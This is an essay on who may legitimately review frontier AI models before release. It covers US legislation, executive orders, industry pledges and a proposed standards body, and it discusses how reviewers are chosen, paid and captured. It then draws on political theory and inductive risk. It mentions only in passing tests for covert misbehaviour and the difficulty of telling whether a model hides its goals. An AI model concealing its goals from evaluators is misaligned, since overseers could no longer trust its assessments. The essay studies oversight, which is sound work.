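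The bill had not become law by December 2026. OpenAI had endorsed its requirement for third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, but that its full text had not appeared ten days later. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.

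The revision matters most to the states. The July version would have stopped them from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors aimed this clause at laws such as Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Trahan's November version would leave state laws in force if they protect the public better than the federal law does. For a voter in Illinois, the choice between the two versions affects whether her state legislature can still authorise stricter reviews after Congress has acted.

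Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to private reviewers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The more modest AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. Under the original SB 813, a private body's certification decision could have determined whether an injured person or the developer bore the cost of an accident. Majone and Tucker worried about this kind of distributive effect, though here the legislature would at least have chosen it openly.

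### Executive Order 14409

Without waiting for Congress, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process for reviewing models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), participation is voluntary and the White House has said it will keep the framework secret.

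The order has some democratic authority, since voters elected the president and can punish his party for what he does, but it has less than a statute would. Congress didn't debate the goal or set limits, and a later president can revoke the order alone. As De Mooy explains, an executive order can't create a new licensing system or new penalties unless it relies on powers that Congress has already granted. Opponents of an earlier order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, make a similar argument. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that the president has no power to eliminate those laws.

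Companies' participation under Order 14409 may also be less voluntary than it looks. During the summer the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy thinks the companies probably cooperate because resisting would hurt them more. If so, the order lacks the companies' free agreement as well as clear legal force.

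Secrecy makes Tucker's conditions almost impossible to apply. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell what goal the reviewers pursue, whether they favour some companies, or whether they follow their own principles. De Mooy would still let the government keep some information secret. She points out that export controls on encryption and computer hardware have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing which capabilities trigger a review, how long the review can last and what happens when that time runs out.

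De Mooy's proposal would turn a private understanding into something like a public procedure. The White House could adopt most of it without waiting for Congress, but the reviewing body would then still lack authority from Congress. To connect the body to the legislature, she suggests that its mandate lapse or return to Congress for renewal if it repeatedly fails to report.

### Pledges by the companies

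On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as part of a self-regulatory framework, with four points centred on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own.

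The companies and the White House added deadlines on December 3. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before finishing the standards the auditors will apply.

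By Tucker's conditions, the deal's main fault is that no legislature set its goal or oversees its result. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in rules that favour accredited firms, but her question is fair. Under a statute such as the FRONTIER Act, a public official with the power to withdraw a licence would audit them.

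A pledge can still have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so against firms that broke public promises about privacy. A company that announced an outside audit and never held one might face a similar case. That case would punish the company for misleading people, but it wouldn't show that the company had the public's permission to decide how much risk was acceptable.

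Embedded evaluators also depend on the companies' promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to admit such evaluators and to coordinate on testing. The METR staff at Anthropic get their authority from an agreement with the company, and no public body appointed them. They may find more than a government inspector would, but citizens have no say in whether they stay.

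Some pledges are looser still. On December 4 King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI to executives from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) reports that under the principles developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but that the principles were not designed to shape future regulation. The King's support may well win them wider acceptance, but it can't give them authority.

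### An industry body without a public supervisor

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a permanent organisation to set safety rules, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026, that the companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The talks had begun before Amodei's call, The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. In late September the three companies hoped to launch the organisation by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

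Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises reports that the proposed authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The plan did not yet specify how the authority would enforce any of this.

The AI companies' plan for a review panel is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA is private and its members pay for it, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The companies' panel would also be private and funded by its members, but the plan leaves out the legal requirement to join, the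 federal oversight and the right of appeal.

That may not have been their first choice. Stan reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. In July, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body that the companies would fund and the federal government would back. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, every frontier model would have to pass them before entering the American market. Amodei preferred a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with statutory power to block unsafe models.

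American courts have drawn a similar line between private bodies that a public authority supervises and those that act alone. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and representatives of most miners set hours and wages for others in the industry. In 1940 it upheld a newer coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission could reject or change them. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped even FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the firm was likely to win its argument that such an expulsion was unconstitutional. If Congress made the new authority's approval a condition of release, it would probably have to have a public agency supervise that authority.

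Until then, the authority can rely on its members' consent. If OpenAI joins and agrees to delay a model that fails the tests, the authority has the right to hold it to that promise. This is real individual consent, but it comes from the companies. Our citizen has promised nothing, and the authority can't accept a risk on her behalf.

### The case for acting without a statute

Defenders of voluntary review can point out that it is available now. The White House accord gave companies about three months to hire auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write its main rules, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and undergo a first audit. A body close to the industry can also change its tests as soon as a new model defeats the old ones, and it can recruit people who know the systems well.

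Legislatures may take even longer than these deadlines suggest. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill, HB 286, that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and that the bill died in the Senate. The public might wait years for a properly authorised panel while companies release models that no outsider has examined.

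Some supporters also fear what a government would do with the power. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits in place of a regulator under White House control. The summer's shutdown of Anthropic's models gives this fear some basis. But this is Majone's argument for independence, and Majone expected a democratic statute to create the independent body. Congress could likewise create a panel that is independent of the president.

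Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when safety becomes expensive. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. A company can leave or ignore a voluntary body just when a failed test would hurt it most. Legislation is slow, but Utah's bill also failed because people with power opposed it. The administration that opposed it later sponsored a voluntary accord, so it can't very convincingly argue that legislation was impossible.

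Whether a voluntary reviewer needs a public mandate depends largely on how its verdict is used. If the law already allows a company to release its model and the reviewer can only persuade it to wait, the public loses nothing and may gain some protection, so the reviewer needs no mandate from voters. That changes if ministers approve a release because the reviewer was satisfied, if courts treat the reviewer's certificate as proof of due care, or if legislators drop a bill because the industry seems to be managing the problem itself. The reviewer would then be deciding for everyone, with authority that only the companies had given it.

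De Mooy worries that the White House's informal process will gradually become the permanent way of governing frontier AI. Stock exchanges offer a precedent. The New York Stock Exchange traces its origins to 1792 and regulated its own members for generations. Congress didn't put exchanges under the SEC's supervision until 1934, after the crash of 1929. A voluntary AI body could make a similar delay less likely by writing an end date into its founding rules, after which it would need a statute to keep issuing verdicts. Its founders would be less certain of its future, but legislators would have a deadline, and nobody could treat a failure to act as consent.

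### Why a popular idea still needs a law

Supporters of a panel might answer that most people want independent experts to test AI, and that a large majority in an opinion poll is enough to count as consent. Such a result would give legislators reason to think a law might be popular, and it would undermine any claim that the public was content to leave safety to the companies.

People who tell a pollster they approve of "independent experts" have not chosen any particular ones. The pollster could ask whether independent experts should test powerful AI before release, or whether a private body that AI companies fund should decide which models are safe. Both questions could describe the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but the second would probably get much less support. Respondents also don't have to settle details like whether the experts may block a release, how much risk they may accept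 and who can dismiss them. If the panel later did badly, the respondents could not withdraw its mandate, and nobody would have to answer to them.

An election comes closer, because it gives someone the power to act. In June 2026 Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote, four months after the White House had condemned his bill, HB 286. But his voters may have had many reasons to choose him, and their choice did not revive the bill. He would still have to introduce a new one and persuade both chambers to pass it.

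## Who sits on the panel and who pays them

A legislature that creates a review panel must also decide who serves on it. Voters will not have elected the seven reviewers who choose which tests to run, which of the developer's claims to doubt and how strongly to word the verdict. A politician can at least point out that she won more votes than her opponent, but the reviewers need some other basis for claiming to act for the public.

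### How an unelected reviewer can represent people

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of the word. A representative may be authorised by the people she represents, or accountable to them. She may represent them descriptively, by resembling them as a good polling sample resembles a country, or substantively, by acting in their interests and responding to their wishes.

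Parliament would authorise the seven by appointing them under a statute. Pitkin thought authorisation alone was not enough for representation. In Hobbes's theory, subjects authorise a sovereign once, and he then represents them whatever he does to them. By much the same reasoning, a properly appointed panel would represent the public even if it never considered them.

METR's president, Chris Painter, has described METR as accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* He may well mean it, but the public can't summon METR's staff, cut their budget or replace them. The seven would be more accountable if they answered to a parliamentary committee that could end their terms.

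A panel of seven is too small to resemble a country's population. If parliament drew seven citizens at random, a minority that made up a tenth of the population would have no member in 48% of draws. With forty members, that would happen in about 1.5% of draws. Reviewers also need rare skills, so any panel will contain a far larger share of machine-learning researchers than the population does. Some variety is still worth having. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued in 1999 that resemblance matters most when a group distrusts those in charge, or when its interests on an issue are still taking shape and party programmes don't yet cover them. Both conditions seem common with AI. A reviewer who had run a hospital's computer systems might ask about failures that six researchers from AI laboratories would not think of.

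Substantive representation is closest to what people presumably want from reviewers, but Pitkin saw a difficulty when the representative knows far more than the represented. If only experts can find the correct answer to a question, asking the public makes no sense, and the expert is looking after people rather than representing them. Pitkin thought political questions were rarely like this, because they mix facts with commitments on which people may reasonably differ. On her view, the seven represent nobody when they measure how often a safeguard fails, any more than a chemist who tests tap water represents the people who drink it. They need a claim to represent the public once they start deciding how many failures are too many.

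Mansbridge suggested in 2009 how such a claim might work. Under her selection model, a principal looks for an agent who already wants the same things, then mostly leaves the agent alone instead of watching closely and punishing failures. This suits technical review, which citizens can't monitor well. But people with the right aims have to exist, and the principal has to be able to recognise them. It should also be possible to remove them if their aims turn out to be different. A reviewer's career gives some evidence of her aims, for example if she once published a result that embarrassed her employer.

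A company that picks its own reviewers can choose people who already share its view of the risks, and then it has no need to pressure them. The reviewers could be entirely honest and still reach the verdict the company hoped for.

### Ways of choosing the seven

At present AI companies usually choose their own reviewers. Reuters reports that experts consider this a threat to the evaluators' independence. One advantage is that a company can invite reviewers without waiting for a law, and it may show more to people it trusts. Ministers also can't use the review to place political allies inside a private firm. But the company may look for a lenient reviewer, or pick a tough one and give it a narrow task. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them four good picks, but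 observes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

A company could let a body one step removed from its managers choose the panel. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, hold no financial stake in the company and can elect directors to its board. The trust may request an external review of Anthropic's risk report but had not done so for the August 2026 edition, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

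If the government appoints the reviewers, as the European Commission does for the EU's scientific panel, the company cannot pick its own judges. But ministers can reward loyalty with seats, and their successors can dismiss the panel. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines and named his own. A government that wanted a favoured company's model on the market could likewise replace reviewers who opposed its release.

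Existing members could choose new ones, as they do in national academies of science. Specialists judge one another's skill better than ministers can, and neither politicians nor companies would have much say. But people tend to think well of those who agree with them, so one school of thought could hold a majority for decades without anyone acting in bad faith.

Alternatively, a minister or an independent committee can nominate candidates and the legislature can vote on them. Candidates have to answer questions in public before they have any power, and the opposition can expose a weak one. But legislators may also bargain over the seats or leave them empty. For five years, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases because the Senate did not confirm enough nominees.

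Parliament could also draw the seven by lot from a list of qualified people. Nobody could arrange for a friend to be on the panel, and a company would have to lobby everyone on the list to be sure of reaching the reviewers in advance. Many courts assign judges to cases at random for similar reasons. But a lottery wouldn't correct bias in the list itself. If four-fifths of the qualified people had worked for the big developers, about one panel in five would consist entirely of their former employees.

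In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees advising the government to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work they have to do, but it doesn't list which points of view count. Consumer groups sued over the make-up of a federal committee on microbes in food and lost in 1989. One of the appeals judges thought courts had no usable standard for such cases. In 2020 a different appeals court held that judges could review a claim of imbalance, in a case about the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had barred scientists from its committees if they held its research grants, but not if they had industry funding. It had presented this as a rule against conflicts of interest, but such rules can also unbalance a committee if they count some sources of funding and not others.

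Balance among the seven might mean including some researchers who think tests for covert misbehaviour exaggerate the danger and others who think the tests miss it. Giving each large developer a seat for the sake of balance would be a mistake. The Act would not help with many current reviews, because it doesn't cover evaluators a company brings in for itself or committees made up entirely of federal employees.

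### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has tried a large-scale version of nomination followed by a vote. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarises research for governments and does not test models. More than 2,600 people applied. The secretary-general proposed forty, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries.

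This gives them a kind of authorisation that no company's evaluators have. It is still remote from the public, since governments cast the votes and some of those governments never face a free election. The panel also covers more countries and disciplines than any group of seven could.

Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be from them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link that would let governments guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology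 firms. The governments also couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, so the founding resolution left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel's report, published in the summer of 2026, names the funders but not the amounts or conditions. The funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. The report also contains no declarations of the members' interests. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the UN's climate panel has a standing committee review them in confidence.

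Tucker and colleagues make a more serious complaint about how the panel reports disagreement. Its mandate requires it to document both consensus and dispute, but the report presents a broad consensus and adds only that "no member endorses every point". A minister reading this can't tell whether a given claim has the support of thirty-nine members or twenty-one, or whether the four members with company jobs voted together. The report also gives catastrophic risk more space than everyday harms such as inequality. Tucker and colleagues note that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, a reader can't tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

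The panel has a reasonable defence. It had about four months to produce a report after first meeting in March, whereas the climate panel takes six or seven years over an assessment. It called the report preliminary in the title and acknowledged, in the caveat about endorsement, that members disagreed. As the critics themselves say, missing declarations are not evidence of capture. One of those critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. But a shortage of time doesn't explain the lack of declarations, since forty people could fill in a form in an afternoon.

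The critics also want governments to pay into a common fund, so that no donor's money supports a particular piece of work. They want the panel to be separate from its secretariat, which sits in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office has policies of its own to promote, and according to Oweke, member states had not wanted the secretariat there.

### Few reviewers, and several routes to capture

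Far fewer people can attack a monitoring system or interpret the records of a training run than can summarise AI research. Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. Three people wrote METR's October assessment of how Anthropic handles misalignment, the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). METR had about 30 staff when a reporter visited for The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described struggling to hire enough researchers. Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and a rule excluding everyone with such a past would also exclude much of the relevant experience.

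A small pool of reviewers makes capture more likely. A captured reviewer has come to serve the interests of those they review, which can happen without bribery and without the reviewer noticing.

Fees are the most obvious way for a developer to influence its evaluators. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would provide embedded evaluators, led by its AI business Faculty. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. In December 2025, Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture built around its Claude models, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture makes money by helping other firms adopt Claude, and a finding that Claude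 was dangerous could hurt that business.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on the day of the announcement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they asked that no frontier AI company own or govern an evaluator, that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies, and that evaluators' pay not depend on their findings. Accenture plainly fails the second condition. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar problem in 2000, when Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

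In Accenture's favour, it is big enough to survive losing one client, and Faculty had worked on safety with both OpenAI and Anthropic before Accenture announced the acquisition, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). Anthropic also concedes that pooled or government sources should eventually fund evaluation.

Non-profits avoid some of this. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. Its money comes mainly from philanthropies. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on its results and does not let developers control its research.

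The prospect of a future job can also bias reviewers, and a ban on fees wouldn't prevent that. A reviewer on a non-profit salary may hope to work for the company whose files she is reading, at several times the pay. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues found that credit-rating analysts gave inflated ratings to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private firms had mostly been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed employers their skill. An AI reviewer could likewise build her reputation by finding a flaw that everyone else had missed. The danger is greatest when one company is the likely employer, so a waiting period before reviewers may join a company they have reviewed seems sensible. Whole organisations can face the same problem. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more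 than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor. Goodfire turned the offer down, but some small firms would accept one.

Companies also control access to the models, documents and staff interviews that reviewers depend on, and a reviewer who offends a developer can lose that access. In May 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* observed that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. No one has shown that this was a punishment, and METR clearly regained access later, but the gap showed how easily the companies could do without reviewers. More recently, Anthropic gave SecureBio limited access for its review of biological risks and said it would consider giving more afterwards. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable.

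Even so, dependence on access has not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. Besides faulting the company's evidence on automated research, METR questioned a staff survey in its case for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could soon be made to replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five had originally thought this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up with them. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them, though it couldn't tell how much. Embedded evaluators will work in the same offices as employees who may face this kind of pressure.

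A shared outlook is the hardest influence to detect, because nobody has to offer or threaten anything. METR rents space in a Berkeley building that it shares with other AI safety groups. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could bias a reviewer in either direction. Someone who has devoted her career to catastrophic risk might trust Anthropic too readily because its staff are her friends, or might exaggerate the danger because she has spent years worrying about it. Reviewers from the same circle may also make the same mistake.

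The circle also affects which dangers get attention. In September 2026, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, co-wrote a paper on outside assessment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because newcomers can't easily comply. It also says that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. Companies may honestly think catastrophe is the most important subject, but it is also convenient for them, since a panel of specialists in sabotage and bioweapons is unlikely to ask whether a model treats job applicants fairly. Bogen once led work on responsible AI at Meta, another sign that most critics with inside knowledge have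 worked in the industry.

### What happened on drug advisory committees

Drug regulation offers evidence on how much financial ties matter. The US Food and Drug Administration often asks committees of outside experts to vote on a drug before it decides. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 of these meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings, yet only 1% of committee members recused themselves. The link between conflicts and votes was weak, and excluding everyone with a conflict would not have reversed any vote studied.

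Genevieve Pham-Kanter later examined votes by more than 1,300 committee members between 1997 and 2011 and found large differences by type of tie. Members without ties had about a 52% chance of voting for a company's product, compared with 63% for members with ties to that company alone and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such tendency. These figures don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may have hired people who already liked their products. That distinction matters less to somebody choosing a panel, since those members are more likely to side with the company in either case.

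A small lean in each member can become a large one in the group. If seven people voted independently, each with a 52% chance of voting yes, a majority would vote yes 54% of the time. If each had a 63% chance, a majority would vote yes 77% of the time. Members of real committees see the same evidence and seldom all have the same tie, which may be why Lurie found no reversed votes. A panel whose members all came through one company would be less protected against this effect.

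Pham-Kanter's results suggest that evaluators should work for several developers instead of one. Accenture plans to work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But this remedy may work less well for AI. A drug company often gains when a rival's product fails, so ties to both may cancel out. AI developers compete too, but a finding that the whole industry's safeguards are inadequate could hurt all of them.

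The FDA also doesn't have to follow its committees' advice. Daval and colleagues found that it acted in line with 88% of 298 committee votes from 2010 to 2021. It approved 97% of the new drugs that had received a positive vote and a third of those that had received a negative one. An earlier study by Audrey Zhang and colleagues, which covered 2008 to 2015 and counted disagreements differently, found that the FDA disagreed with its committees in 22% of cases. The FDA was stricter than the committee in about three-quarters of those.

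In one notorious case, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021 against the judgment of its advisory committee. The previous November, ten committee members had voted that a key trial was not good primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. Three members resigned in protest at the approval. Because the committee had voted in public, everyone could at least see that the agency had overruled it. If the seven reviewers gave their advice privately, a minister could overrule them, or wrongly attribute a decision to their advice, without the public knowing.

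### Separating payment from choice

Developers can pay for reviews without choosing the reviewers. Banks had been choosing and paying the credit-rating agencies that rated their products, so in 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan under which a public board would assign agencies to certain new securities. The final law replaced the plan with a required study of the problem.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar idea in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, but the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These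 auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

A government could set up a similar scheme for AI, funded by a compulsory levy on frontier developers so that no company could stop paying when it disliked a verdict. The lottery would need more teams than now exist, since a draw between two or three familiar organisations would change little. The repeat inspections would be the hardest part to copy. An inspector in Gujarat could return to the chimney with her own instruments and get a reliable reading. For AI, a second team could rerun some of the first team's attacks on a safeguard, but it has no comparably reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its goals.

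## Which questions experts may settle

Even a well-chosen panel that takes no money from the industry could make choices that belong to the public. Defenders of expert review usually reply that the public chooses the ends and the experts judge only the means. Parliament decides how much danger the country will accept in return for a new model's benefits, and the seven reviewers judge whether the model stays within that limit. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, recommends a similar mix of public and expert decision-making for the EU. She points out that many decisions about AI depend on social effects that people can judge without technical training.

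If this division worked, it would answer much of the objection. Citizens still couldn't check the reviewers' reasoning, but they would have decided what the reviewers should look for and how much danger was too much.

### Citizens in the driver's seat

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano develops this answer in his chapter of the 2012 collection *Deliberative Systems*. He argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims, by which he means everything people value for its own sake and the trade-offs between those things. Parties offer packages of aims, voters choose among them and legislators bargain over the result. Experts and officials then work out how to achieve the agreed aims.

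Christiano thinks people learn about their own values and interests from everyday life, whereas hardly anyone learns economics that way. Scientific theories can reflect the interests of one social group, but he thinks political aims do so far more. People therefore have a stronger claim to an equal vote on political aims than on scientific theories.

Politicians still have to use theories they don't understand. Christiano proposes treating the expert community as a filter that rules out theories hardly any specialist accepts. Politicians may choose among the rest, even if they can't say why their choice is the best one. For the filter to work, experts must compete with one another and have reputations to lose. It also requires intermediaries, such as a policy analyst who can follow most of an economist's argument and explain it to a legislator.

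In AI review, many views pass the filter, including opposite views about whether tests for covert misbehaviour exaggerate the danger. Christiano accepts that a politician's choice between such views will be partly arbitrary. But a minister could wait to see which view favours the company he likes, and then adopt it.

The model also demands a lot from voters, whose choice of aims must be definite enough to guide policy (Christiano 2019). Most people presumably want AI to be both safe and useful, but few have said how much usefulness they would give up for a little more safety. If parliament only tells the seven reviewers to approve AI models with an "acceptable" risk, the reviewers have to decide the trade-off themselves. Christiano adds that citizens need reasonable confidence that the state is pursuing their aims. A panel's verdict can hardly give them that confidence if they don't know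 which trade-off the panel used.

### Kitcher's ideal conversation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher goes further and brings the public's values into science itself. He began by asking which questions scientists should study. In "well-ordered science", they study the questions a group of citizens would choose after learning from scientists what each line of research might bring and considering one another's needs.

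Kitcher later applied the idea to the acceptance of results. As Matthew Brown's review of *Science in a Democratic Society* explains, Kitcher thinks scientists accept a claim as public knowledge when they judge it "true enough" and significant enough. Both judgements involve values, and Kitcher holds that nobody is an expert on values. He therefore wants the judgements to rest on standards that all human beings, present and future, would endorse in an ideal conversation. He also wants the public to understand scientists' methods well enough to trust them.

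Nobody can actually hold Kitcher's ideal conversation. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, objects that many of democracy's benefits come from people actually taking part, so an imaginary procedure doesn't produce them. We are also bad at predicting what ideal citizens would decide. Seven reviewers who tried might well conclude that ideal citizens would agree with them. Brown worries that Kitcher seems content to let an elite decide, provided the results come close to the ideal. Like hypothetical consent, the ideal conversation can help exclude indefensible standards, but somebody with real authority has to choose among those that remain.

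### Why a standard of proof depends on values

Kitcher's claim about "true enough" comes from an older argument. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

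Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In ordinary statistics, for example, when there is no real effect, a researcher who uses the common 5% significance level will wrongly report one about one time in twenty. She can make the test stricter, but then she will miss more real effects. Reviewers who examine an AI model face the same choice between false alarms and missed dangers. Better evidence can reduce both, but with the evidence they have, they can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

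The philosopher Isaac Levi replied to Rudner in 1960 that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act, and that only the second requires a judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong. That distinction may let scientists avoid such judgements in research that nobody is about to use, but a panel that tells a government whether to allow a release can't avoid them.

### The same facts and opposite verdicts

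Suppose the seven have to recommend either releasing a model or holding it back. If they release a dangerous model, society suffers a loss L. If they hold back a safe one, society forgoes a benefit B.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Loss of L | No loss |
| Hold back | No loss | Loss of B |

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected loss is p × L from releasing it and (1 − p) × B from holding it back. Release has the smaller expected loss when pL is less than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p is below B/(B + L).

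Two of the reviewers, Ruth and Daniel, agree that p is 0.5%. Ruth thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as losing the model's benefits. Her threshold is 1/101, or about 0.99%, so she favours release. Daniel thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad. His threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.10%, so he wants to hold the model back. At a probability of 0.5%, the verdict changes when the ratio of L to B reaches 199.

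More testing will end their disagreement only if it moves p below 0.10% or above 0.99%. Otherwise they have to argue about how to compare deaths with lost income, or how much weight to give people who might be cured sooner with the model's help, and neither of them learned the answer by studying machine learning.

A company can reach a different verdict from the public in the same way. Suppose Daniel's ratio is right for society as a whole, but the developer would collect all of the benefit and pay for only a tenth of the damage before going bankrupt. The developer's ratio is then 100, and it would release the model at a probability of 0.5% without being wrong about any fact.

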